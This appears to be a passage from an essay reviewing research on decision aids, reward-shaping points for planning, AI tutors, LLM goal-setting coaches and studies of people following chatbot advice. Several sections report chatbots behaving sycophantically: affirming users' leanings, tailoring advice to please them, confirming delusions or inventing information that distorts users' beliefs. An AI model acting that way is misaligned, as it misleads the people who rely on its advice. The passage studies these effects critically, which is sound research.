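If 40 patients in 100 made a value-congruent choice under usual care, a 1.75-fold increase would raise the number to 70, with a statistical range of about 58 to 85. This is the best evidence so far that better information about means, together with questions about what matters, can help people choose by their own standards. But only about a tenth of the trials contribute to it, and the certainty is lower than for knowledge. Usual care also varied. It could mean general patient information or nothing at all, according to Cochrane's summary for the public, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any relevant information rather than from the aid's particular design.

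Stacey and colleagues find no difference in regret, a result that is harder to interpret. They class regret as a possible harm of the aids, and on that point the finding is reassuring, since patients who took a larger part in the decision did not regret it more. Although better choices might be expected to produce less regret, regret is a poor test of the aids' benefit because someone who never learned about a better option has little reason to regret missing it.

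The trials also don't show whether patients got what they wanted from the treatment they chose. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, notes that none of them measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. There is also too little evidence on whether patients kept to the option they chose. A patient who picks physiotherapy over surgery to avoid a long recovery makes a choice that fits her values at the time, even if she stops going after two weeks.

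### Whether values moved

The congruence measure compares a patient's choice with her *informed* values, meaning what she says matters to her once she has the information. It cannot by itself show whether she held those values beforehand. Ana might enrol because an aid corrected her estimate, or because its attractive description of student life made her care less about her evenings. A trial would record a well-informed choice that matches her values in both cases.

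For the same reason, the reduced indecision about values has two possible explanations. The exercises may help patients notice what they already care about, or patients may form a view while doing them. Measuring attitudes before and after would not show which is right, because an attitude to mammography combines beliefs about what the test does with feelings about those effects, so it should change when the beliefs change.

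The school lists in North Carolina raise the same difficulty. Hastings and Weinstein cite a related analysis in which the information doubled the weight parents placed on test scores, as inferred from their choices. They suggest that many parents may have cared about academic results all along but found the scores hard to collect and compare. Yet the sheet carried the school district's logo and ranked schools by score, so it may also have led some parents to believe they ought to care about scores, and the applications would look the same either way.

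Questions that hold the consequences fixed could separate changes in beliefs from changes in values. A researcher could ask Ana, before and after she sees the employment figures, how many evenings a week she would give up for a certain income. The figures give her no reason to change her answer, so if it changed by more than such answers usually vary, something in the advice had probably changed her values. Jensen asked the boys what they expected to earn with and without more school, so he could show that their beliefs had changed. He did not report how much the money mattered to them compared with what they would give up to stay in class.

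## Can a machine teach or prompt better planning?

People can have the right information and still plan badly. Someone may know what a finished report is worth to her but watch a video instead, because writing takes effort now and the reward comes later. Telling her the facts again is unlikely to help. In 2019 the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues proposed giving people points for intermediate steps. ELLIS's project page, *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, describes the basic idea as matching each action's immediate reward to its long-term value.

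### Points for intermediate steps

The method describes a task as a set of states, such as "nothing written" and "draft finished", with actions that lead from one state to another. The value of a state, V, is the total reward a person can still expect from there if she chooses as well as possible. Each action then earns:

points = γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lieder and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a person will be able to keep working toward a goal. For example, a company may go bankrupt before an employee gets the promotion she is working toward.

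Suppose Ana has enrolled and has a report to write. Drafting it has a reward of −5 because of the effort, submitting it has a reward of 20, and watching a video instead has a reward of 2. Without discounting (γ = 1), a finished draft has a value of 20. Her present position has a value of 15, because her best plan is to draft and submit. After she submits the report or watches the video, the value is 0 because she has nothing more to gain.

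| Step | Reward to Ana | Points | Score with points | Score if submitting is worth only 4 to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | −5 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Submit | 20 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 | −16 |
| Draft and submit, in total | 15 | −15 | 0 | −16 |
| Watch the video | 2 | 0 − 15 = −15 | −13 | −13 |

If Ana looks only one step ahead, she sees −5 for drafting and 2 for the video, so she watches the video. With the points, she sees 0 for drafting and −13 for the video, so she drafts. This works in general as long as the values are right, because the method subtracts the same V(present state) from each of her options. The highest-scoring option is therefore the one with the best combination of immediate reward and later prospects.

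The points also leave the best plan unchanged. This follows from the shaping theorem, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved for machines that learn from rewards. Drafting adds the draft's value of 20, and submitting subtracts it. Ana also loses the starting value of 15 whichever plan she follows. Drafting and submitting therefore beats the video by 13, with or without points.

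The bonuses cancel even if the values behind them are wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a designer can assign any number to each state without changing the best plan. It also shows that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other kind of change preserves the best plan in every task. Suppose an app gave Ana 5 points whenever she opened her draft and took none away when she closed it. She could collect points all evening by opening and closing the file. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in machine learning to bonuses that do not cancel.

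The theorem guarantees much less for someone who looks only one step ahead. Suppose the report is for an optional course, and submitting it is worth only 4 to Ana, but the app still assumes 20. Her best plan is now the video, because drafting and submitting the report would leave her at −1. If she adds up the whole path, including the points, she gets −16 for the report and −13 for the video, so she still chooses correctly. If she looks one step ahead, she sees 0 for drafting and −13 for the video, so she starts writing. Once she has a draft, she may as well submit it, and she ends up 3 points worse off than if she had never opened the app.

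The guarantee therefore covers people who already plan ahead, but not the short-sighted users the tool is meant for, who do whatever the app's estimate favors. Some errors in that estimate are harmless. The report and the video tie when submitting is worth 7, so if the app estimates 20 and the true value is 12, Ana still gets the right prompt because both values are above 7.

Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that computing the ideal points requires perfect knowledge of a person's situation and preferences. ELLIS mentions plans to personalize the points by inverse reinforcement learning, the method that led to the wrong conclusion about Ana's decision to stay at home. It could lead to a similar mistake here. If Ana watched the video and the system treated that as her best choice, it would infer that submitting was worth at most 7 to her. It would then stop prompting her to write, even if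 she badly wanted the report done.

### Experiments with points

Lieder and colleagues first tested the method on a game in which 186 people routed an aeroplane between six cities. Each flight made a profit or a loss, and players often miss the best route because they don't look past a large loss on the way. The median player lost 18.75 points per trial without help, but gained 5.00 per trial when the ideal points were added to the payoffs. Both results count only the original payoffs, not the added points.

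Another group received a bonus of 50 for every flight that took them closer to the most profitable city, with no deduction for flying away from it. This bonus made a bad shortcut look like the best route, and the group did no better than players without help. A rougher version of Lieder's points, also based on distance to that city but with deductions for moving away, improved results, though less than the ideal points did.

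The players knew none of this, because the researchers had changed the payoffs on the map. They could do well by taking the better-looking flight each time, so the result does not show that they had become better planners. In a second experiment, players saw the original payoffs and also received stars. When the number of stars combined the payoff and the points, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per trial to a gain of $0.17. When the stars stood for the points alone and players had to add the two themselves, results did not detectably improve.

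The third experiment was closer to everyday life. Participants had ten days to write five short essays, and earned $20 only if they finished all five. Of those whose to-do list showed Lieder's points, 85 percent finished, compared with 56 percent of the others. Some of the others saw the same number of points beside every task, and they did no better than those who saw none. Lieder's points mainly helped people get started. Of the people who saw them, 87 percent completed a first essay, compared with 60 percent of the others, and almost everyone who completed one went on to complete all five.

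A fourth experiment added five more essays that took about as much work but paid only $1 in total. Among people who saw Lieder's points, 11 percent spent time on the $1 project, compared with 33 percent of those without points and 42 percent of those whose points depended only on task length. Lieder's points did not clearly increase the share who finished the $20 project, perhaps because the longer list discouraged everyone. People who saw points did not report feeling less free or more manipulated, but only about 50 people answered those questions.

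These are early results from small groups of paid online workers, with fewer than 30 people in each version of the essay experiment. Lieder and colleagues also knew what finishing was worth to the participants because they were paying for it. An app that helps people with their own goals would have to estimate what reaching those goals is worth to them.

### A tutor that comments on how people plan

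In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Callaway, Jain, Lieder and colleagues tried to train people to plan without help. Participants moved a spider from the centre of a web to one of its edges in three steps. Each location hid a gain or loss of up to 4 at the first step, 8 at the second and 48 at the third. Participants could pay $1 in the game to click on a location and reveal its value. The clicks let the researchers see which outcomes people considered and in what order.

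A program calculated that the best strategy, counting the cost of the clicks, is to look at the final locations first and, on finding a 48, go there without checking anything on the way. The first two steps together can add or subtract at most 12, so even the worst route to a 48 is as good as the best route to a 24. For Ana, planning in this order would mean finding out which jobs nursing graduates get before comparing timetables.

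The tutor gave feedback on each click. After a poor one, it made the player wait and highlighted the locations she should have inspected. The wait grew with the value she lost by not making the best click. A second group received feedback only on their moves, such as a message that they should have gone left, and a third practised without feedback.

All three groups then played without any help. On a scale where 0 is the result of choosing at random and 100 is the best possible, people trained by the tutor scored 94.4. People who had practised without feedback scored 77.0, and those with feedback on their moves scored 73.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback on moves probably did not help because the rewards changed every round, so knowing that left had been right in one round was no help in the next. People trained by the tutor had learned to look first at a final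 location, which they did in 98 percent of rounds, compared with about 65 percent in the other two groups.

Callaway and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other tasks:

| Test | Trained by the tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder flight-planning game, straight afterwards | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder flight-planning game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
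| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The benefit lasted at least a day, but the rise from 74.6 to 81.2 does not mean that anyone improved overnight, because different people took each test. In the road trip, players looked up hotel prices and had to finish in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities. The tutor's advantage was much smaller here, and its lead over feedback on moves could be due to chance. The researchers had told everyone that the web game was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to a road trip. Few people would get such a hint outside an experiment, where Callaway and colleagues expect less transfer.

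People also overused what they had learned. In a further experiment, they kept looking at final locations first even though this gave them no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and want this problem solved before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

Showing people a good intermediate goal may not be enough to improve their planning. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, studied people playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Some players saw a halfway position that the best route passes through. They solved 52.5 percent of the practice puzzles, compared with 58 percent for players without help. Players who were told after each move whether it had brought them closer to the target solved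 91.5 percent.

On a harder puzzle without feedback, players who had practised without help solved 28 percent, and those who had seen only the halfway position solved 22 percent. Players who had received feedback on their moves solved 41 percent, and those who had received both feedback and the halfway position solved 54 percent. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the halfway position on its own confused people by giving them two targets to think about. With 20 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. Feedback on moves may have worked better here than in the web game because the puzzle's rules never changed, so players could use what they learned in one round in the next.

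### Nudges and boosts

Lieder's points are close to a nudge, while the tutor is what Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff call a boost. A nudge, such as a default rule, steers people without taking away options or paying them to comply. *Be Happy*, an article on well-being policy, mentions cafeterias that offer only small plates to reduce food waste. Diners waste less without having to think about it. A boost improves a person's skill at deciding, which she can then use as she likes. According to *Nudge strategies for behavior-based prevention and control of neglected tropical diseases*, nudges use people's biases, while boosts train people to apply simple decision rules.

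The to-do list lets users choose any task, and they earn nothing extra for following the points. But it relies on the same attraction to immediate rewards that makes people put off their work. If Ana stopped using it, she might go back to watching videos. Lieder and colleagues consider whether people who get used to points might plan worse without them. A preliminary follow-up suggested they do not when the task stays the same, but it did not test other tasks. The tutor's pupils, by contrast, took their tests after the tutor had stopped helping them.

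Nudges and boosts overlap in practice. The players with stars had read that the stars predicted their long-run earnings, so the stars also informed them. According to *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting*, boosts in Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's sense coincide with what Sunstein calls educative nudges. A boost also doesn't have to work by giving people reasons. Callaway and colleagues' players learned partly because the tutor made bad planning unpleasant. Showing players what they should have clicked had no detectable effect without the waiting penalty, and the penalty alone did not work either.

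The distinction still matters when the machine is wrong about what someone wants. An app that overestimates how much Ana cares about a report pushes her to write it. A tutor doesn't need that estimate, because Ana decides for herself how good each final outcome is. But the tutor can be wrong about her circumstances. It assumes that distant outcomes differ more than near ones, and if that isn't true of her decision, she may apply its lesson where it doesn't help.

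### Goal-setting coaches

Neither an app that awards points nor a tutor for a spider game can discuss a goal in a person's own words. *What is Rationality Enhancement?*, which sets out goals for this kind of research, includes the aim of creating assistants that help people work out what their goals are as well as how to achieve them. Chatbots based on language models can at least have such a conversation about goals, and several recent trials have tested them as coaches. Unlike general chatbots, these coaches follow a set procedure.

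*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2024 experiment in which 543 people in Britain were asked to set a personal goal and make an if-then plan for it. Such a plan ties an action to a situation, such as going for a run after getting home on Mondays. One group read general instructions and typed in their answers, much as on a form. The other groups went through the process step by step with a chatbot. For some of these groups, the chatbot also used the language model GPT-4o to suggest examples, give feedback, or both.

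Goals and if-then plans both scored highest when people received feedback. On a scale from 0 to 4, goal specificity averaged 2.15 with the form, 2.74 with step-by-step guidance and 3.41 with guidance and feedback. Plan quality rose from 0.85 to 2.11 and then 3.29. Adding examples tailored to the user to the guidance, without feedback, did not improve scores. The specificity result is partly built into the design, because raters scored whether a goal had a time frame and a measurable outcome, and the feedback chatbot required people to supply both before continuing.

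The better-formulated goals did not make people more determined. Average commitment was 4.22 out of 5 with the form and 3.96 with the chatbot that combined guidance, suggestions and feedback. People's stated intention to act was no higher with the chatbot either. The experiment ended after one session, so it could not show whether anyone carried out their plans.

*Bloom* (2025) followed 54 people for four weeks as they used an exercise app with or without a language-model coach. The number who reached the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled across the two groups, but in this small, short study, data from wearable devices showed no clear advantage for the coach. People who had the coach enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it was good for their health, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They also spent more than five times as long in the app,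 which may have helped change their attitudes, but *Bloom* raises the possibility of attachment and overreliance.

In a larger trial, people did report more progress. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed people to three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. Their preprint, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, has not been peer reviewed. One group talked for about 22 minutes to "Leon", a coach based on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and the third only entered their goals. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 without support.

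Only the difference between Leon and no support was statistically significant. Leon did not detectably outperform the written questionnaire, which needs no language model. Dropout may have biased that comparison, because the questionnaire took at least 20 minutes and 53 people in that group gave up before finishing it. Those who persisted may have been unusually determined, which would have made the questionnaire look more effective than it was.

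People who talked to Leon felt more accountable, meaning they expected to answer for their progress. Schimpf and colleagues conclude that this is the coach's clearest advantage over written questions, because people who felt more accountable also reported more progress. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers did not assign people to feel accountable, so those who did may have been more motivated to begin with. Accountability also did not significantly explain the difference in progress between the Leon group and the group with no support, even though accountability differed most between those two groups.

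Leon did not bring people's goals closer to their own motives. The researchers asked whether participants pursued each goal because they enjoyed or valued it, or because of guilt or outside pressure, and the three groups gave similar answers. The researchers also did not check whether a goal was a good means to anything else. For example, someone who took a management course to earn more would count as a success if she kept up with the reading, even if her firm was about to cut its managers.

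The conversation affected which goals people chose. Everyone was told to set career goals, but 40 percent of the goals set with Leon had nothing to do with work, compared with 11 percent after the written questions and 13 percent without support. Leon had instructions to follow users who said other things mattered more to them. Schimpf and colleagues think the conversation may have uncovered priorities that people already had. The percentages fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Leon had introduced some of those goals itself.

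## What happens when people take advice from chatbots?

Unlike the people who talked to Leon, many people describe a problem to a general chatbot and ask what to do. If Ana did this, a researcher could later check whether she followed the advice, whether it led her to a better decision, whether she was better off afterwards, and how highly she rated the chatbot. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, because Ana might follow bad advice or rate a chatbot highly even though its advice made no difference.

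Few studies measure all four. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (*The social consequences of AI delegation*, 2026) note that most research on the subject covers how people intend to use AI or say they use it, and seldom observes them relying on it in a decision that matters. Some recent studies come closer to observing this, using chatbots that nobody had told to promote a particular option.

### Following advice without feeling better

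*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers or relationships, and most then discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the same model about their hobbies and interests.

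Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which got suggestions about hobbies, 59.5 percent said the same. People with very severe problems followed the advice least often, but 62 percent of them still did. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. A language model rated the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggestion was.

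Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people fail to adjust their reliance on AI to the risks, but someone with a serious problem also has more to gain from good advice. The quality of the advice is harder to judge. A program trained on the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors checked every reply, and after a manual review the researchers considered only 0.09 percent potentially harmful. The program blocked such replies before anyone saw them. But harmless advice is not necessarily the best available, and the trial did not test whether people made better decisions.

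The study did measure whether participants felt better. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, possibly only because motivated people are more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent and slightly improved users' later well-being, though not beyond that of the hobby group.

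These results don't show that the advice was useless, because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot and nobody knows how they would have fared without one. Three weeks is also too short to judge some advice. If Ana enrolled on good advice, by then she would have lost her evenings and gained no income, so her correct decision might look like a failure on a well-being questionnaire. Three weeks should be long enough to notice a benefit from other advice, such as how to settle a quarrel with a friend.

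### An agreeable chatbot that improved some decisions

A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear might push them further in the direction they already favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decision problems, such as estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger, or dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund. Each person faced ten of the problems. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

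In the sharing problem, for example, some people leaned toward sending little and others toward sending a substantial amount. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the two groups' final choices in this and every other problem. The gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and about 0.81 with one. The conversations therefore narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group accounting for about half of the change.

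This happened even though the replies were sycophantic. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument to users whose initial leaning the argument supported, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77 percent, and the gap between the two groups no longer shrank by a detectable amount, though it did not grow either. Sycophancy evidently had some influence, but Conlon and Schwardmann think useful information outweighed it in the ordinary version. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap in choices.

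On problems with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller, which is direct evidence of modestly better decisions. On the other problems, Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence is that people became more certain they had chosen well. That evidence is weak, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even further but apparently reduced errors less.

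It also isn't clearly good for people's choices to become more similar. Two people who share different amounts of money may both be acting on their own values. If a chatbot's advice brings those amounts closer, each person may have noticed a consideration they had overlooked, or both may have drifted toward what the advice presents as reasonable. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that the second could happen on a larger scale, as millions of people consult similar systems and start to make similar decisions.

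### High ratings and unchanged donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided alone. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

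People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Their donations did not differ detectably:

| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

With about 140 people in each group, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that AI advice could have lowered donations by up to £10 or raised them by about £1.

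The donations may have been similar because the advisers recommended similar amounts. When the AI named a figure, its recommendations averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. A language model that graded the transcripts judged that 87 percent of the AI advisers had affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47 percent of the human advisers.

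The ratings partly reflect how little the human advisers did. They were paid strangers who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. Ana is more likely to be choosing between a chatbot and either a friend or a nurse who knows the local hospital. People also rated an adviser as less manipulative when they thought it agreed with them more, so a favorable rating is weak evidence that the advice was independent.

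Experts have also rated AI advice highly. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), they ranked it above the most popular Reddit replies for overall quality, effectiveness and warmth. Opinions of a chatbot can also change with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. How competent and useful they found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A rating after one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how regular users see a chatbot.

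### Who gains from advice?

The average effect of a chatbot's advice can hide gains for some people and losses for others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an early field experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs over five months and gave a randomly chosen group of them a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent.

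The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the struggling owners tended to pick generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could lower revenue or raise costs when they did not suit the business. All the owners presumably wanted to earn more, and the assistant offered them many plausible ways to do so. It left them to judge which would work in their own market, and some judged badly. Newer models might be better at helping owners make that judgement, but we cannot tell from this trial.

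Chatbots' financial advice may differ depending on who asks. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that language models generally encourage people to spend less, save more for retirement and invest more in shares. But prompts written by women, or by people who know less about finance, received recommendations that would lead to less wealth. This finding covers only the recommendations, not what people did with their money. A cautious investor may accept less wealth in exchange for lower risk, but it would be a worse result for her if the model had merely assumed from the way she wrote that she was cautious.

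In a larger experiment, covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to safeguards developers build in to limit their legal liability, although a careful doctor might also warn patients about antibiotics.

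Treatment shifted in the same direction. Without the chatbot, 87 percent of visits led to a prescription and 23 percent included a test. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the prescription rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the testing rate by 2.7. Only 17 percent of the patients offered the chatbot used it, and the researchers estimate that among those users, the prescription rate fell by 27 points and the testing rate rose by 16. The changes occurred mainly with doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views.

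Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients ended up better off. Overuse of these drugs is well documented, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have missed a drug they needed or had an unnecessary test. Patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but this result is only marginally significant and has several possible explanations. They also said they were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though the survey samples were small. A chatbot can therefore influence someone's treatment partly by making her less willing to listen to another adviser.

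### Distorted beliefs and borrowed judgements in real conversations

Experiments involve short conversations on topics that researchers consider safe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude outside experiments, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

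They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into the view that economic needs come before nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

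Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's. For beliefs, "severe" meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgements, it meant that the user systematically left moral judgements to the chatbot. For actions, it meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

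Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

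The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but a person whose values had shifted this way might never notice or mention it.

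In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what pleases people in the moment may conflict with their longer-term interests, or that some people want to hand over decisions. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain.

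The rates can be too low or too high. They miss anyone who followed bad advice and never came back to say so, but they count someone who leaves many decisions to the chatbot as a severe case even if every answer suits her. The study also cannot weigh harm against benefit, because it grades a conversation that corrected a false belief the same as one that had no effect. A transcript also cannot show what the person would have believed or done without the chatbot. For example, someone who thinks her neighbours are spying on her might have found encouragement elsewhere.

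### Why the results differ

| Study | Followed the advice? | Better decision? | Better off later? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 75.6% said so, against 59.5% for hobby advice | not tested | no more than after talking about hobbies | as helpful as hobby advice |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | choices moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together | smaller errors where a correct answer existed | not tested | more sycophantic version rated less useful |
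| Maier and colleagues | no detectable change in donations | no correct answer | not tested | well above human advisers |
| Otis and colleagues | yes, but selectively | depended on which advice owners chose | struggling owners lost, others may have gained | not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | fewer prescriptions, more tests | unclear | unclear | lower satisfaction with the visit |
| Sharma and colleagues | some users acted on it | some regretted it | not tested | more approval where the potential for distortion was higher |

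How useful a chatbot's advice is depends heavily on what the chatbot can know. In Conlon and Schwardmann's problems, the description usually contained nearly everything needed for a good answer, and a sycophantic reply could still include a useful fact or calculation. But a shop owner's best price depends on customers the chatbot has never seen, and in a conversation about whether a partner is manipulative, it usually gets only one side. Sharma and colleagues found that the distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking, where the chatbot has few facts of its own to check the user's account against. People liked extra sycophancy less in the experiment than in real life, perhaps because participants had a problem to solve and money to earn, while someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support.

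How helpful a chatbot's advice looks also depends on the comparison group. Advice that looks impressive compared with two sentences from a stranger can look ordinary compared with a pleasant chat about gardening. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with deciding alone, which is closest to Ana's choice of whether to consult one at all, but the decisions in their study took minutes and involved small sums. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to serious crises, so what we know about advice in high-stakes situations comes mostly from self-reports and transcripts.

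People also differ in how settled their views are before they ask. The donors with an adviser had to name an amount before the conversation, and that figure predicted their final donation very closely. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had stated only a direction, which left them more room to adjust their answers. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. The Dominican study suggests a similar pattern, since the earnings figures could change the plans only of boys who did not already know them. A chatbot can teach Ana something while she underestimates her chances of a secure income. If she already knew the figures and asked only whether her evenings were worth giving up, it might agree with whichever answer she was leaning toward.

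## Can advice about means leave a person's values untouched?

Ana began her arithmetic with values she already had, 100 for a secure income and 20 for her evenings. An adviser who corrects only her estimate of the chances seems to leave these values alone, assuming they are definite before the conversation starts and don't change during it. Philosophers and psychologists have questioned both assumptions, and there is now some experimental evidence too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that people's stated values shifted after a few minutes with a chatbot, even though it had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values.

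### Ends that are still vague

By "a secure income", Ana could mean a permanent contract or enough money to support her parents if they fall ill. She may not have needed to choose between the two until she started comparing jobs. Suppose that 70 percent of nursing graduates get a permanent contract, but only 45 percent earn enough to support two more people. If she means the contract, the degree scores 50, against 30 for staying. If she means the larger income, and her chance of it without the degree is still 30 percent, the degree scores 25 and staying is better. An adviser that quotes only the 70 percent figure has chosen a meaning of "secure" for her, even though it has only stated a fact.

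In ordinary means-ends reasoning, the end is settled and the person looks for something that will bring it about. A drug, for example, is a means to relieving pain because it causes the relief. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) finds a second relation in Aristotle, in which something contributes to an end by being part of it. An evening with her parents is part of a close family life for Ana, rather than a cause of one. She can't learn from employment figures which parts matter. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thought that discovering and specifying the end was itself an intellectual problem and required practical wisdom.

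The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took a more radical view. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held in 1962 that all practical reasoning is about ends, and that working out the means is theoretical reasoning. On this view, when Ana looks up what nurses earn, she is only learning how the world works. She starts to reason practically when she asks what she wants the money for.

A follower of Hume can accept that people think about their ends but deny that reason can tell them which ends to adopt. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, takes this objection seriously because he too thinks that a person's reasons for acting must connect with what motivates her. His alternative is specification, in which someone replaces an end with a more definite one. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he notes that her other ends, which may conflict, affect how she should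 specify an end, and he asks how she can avoid doing so arbitrarily.

Specifying a goal is sometimes just means-ends reasoning about a further goal. If Ana wants security so that she can stop worrying, she can ask which kind of income would stop the worry. But if both meanings of "secure" suit her other aims equally well, she could easily adopt whichever one the adviser mentions first.

### Values that form during questions and actions

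An adviser might avoid this by asking Ana what she wants before telling her anything, but asking can also affect her answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research, including work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which suggests that people often form their preferences on the spot. What they say they prefer can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the figures are equivalent.

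Ana might say she would give up four evenings a week for a secure income, but name an enormous sum when asked how much money she would want for giving up one evening. Neither answer is necessarily the true one. This complicates testing the effect of advice by asking her the same question before and after she sees the employment figures, because the first question may itself lead her to form a view. A researcher would need a comparison group that answered the question twice without getting any advice.

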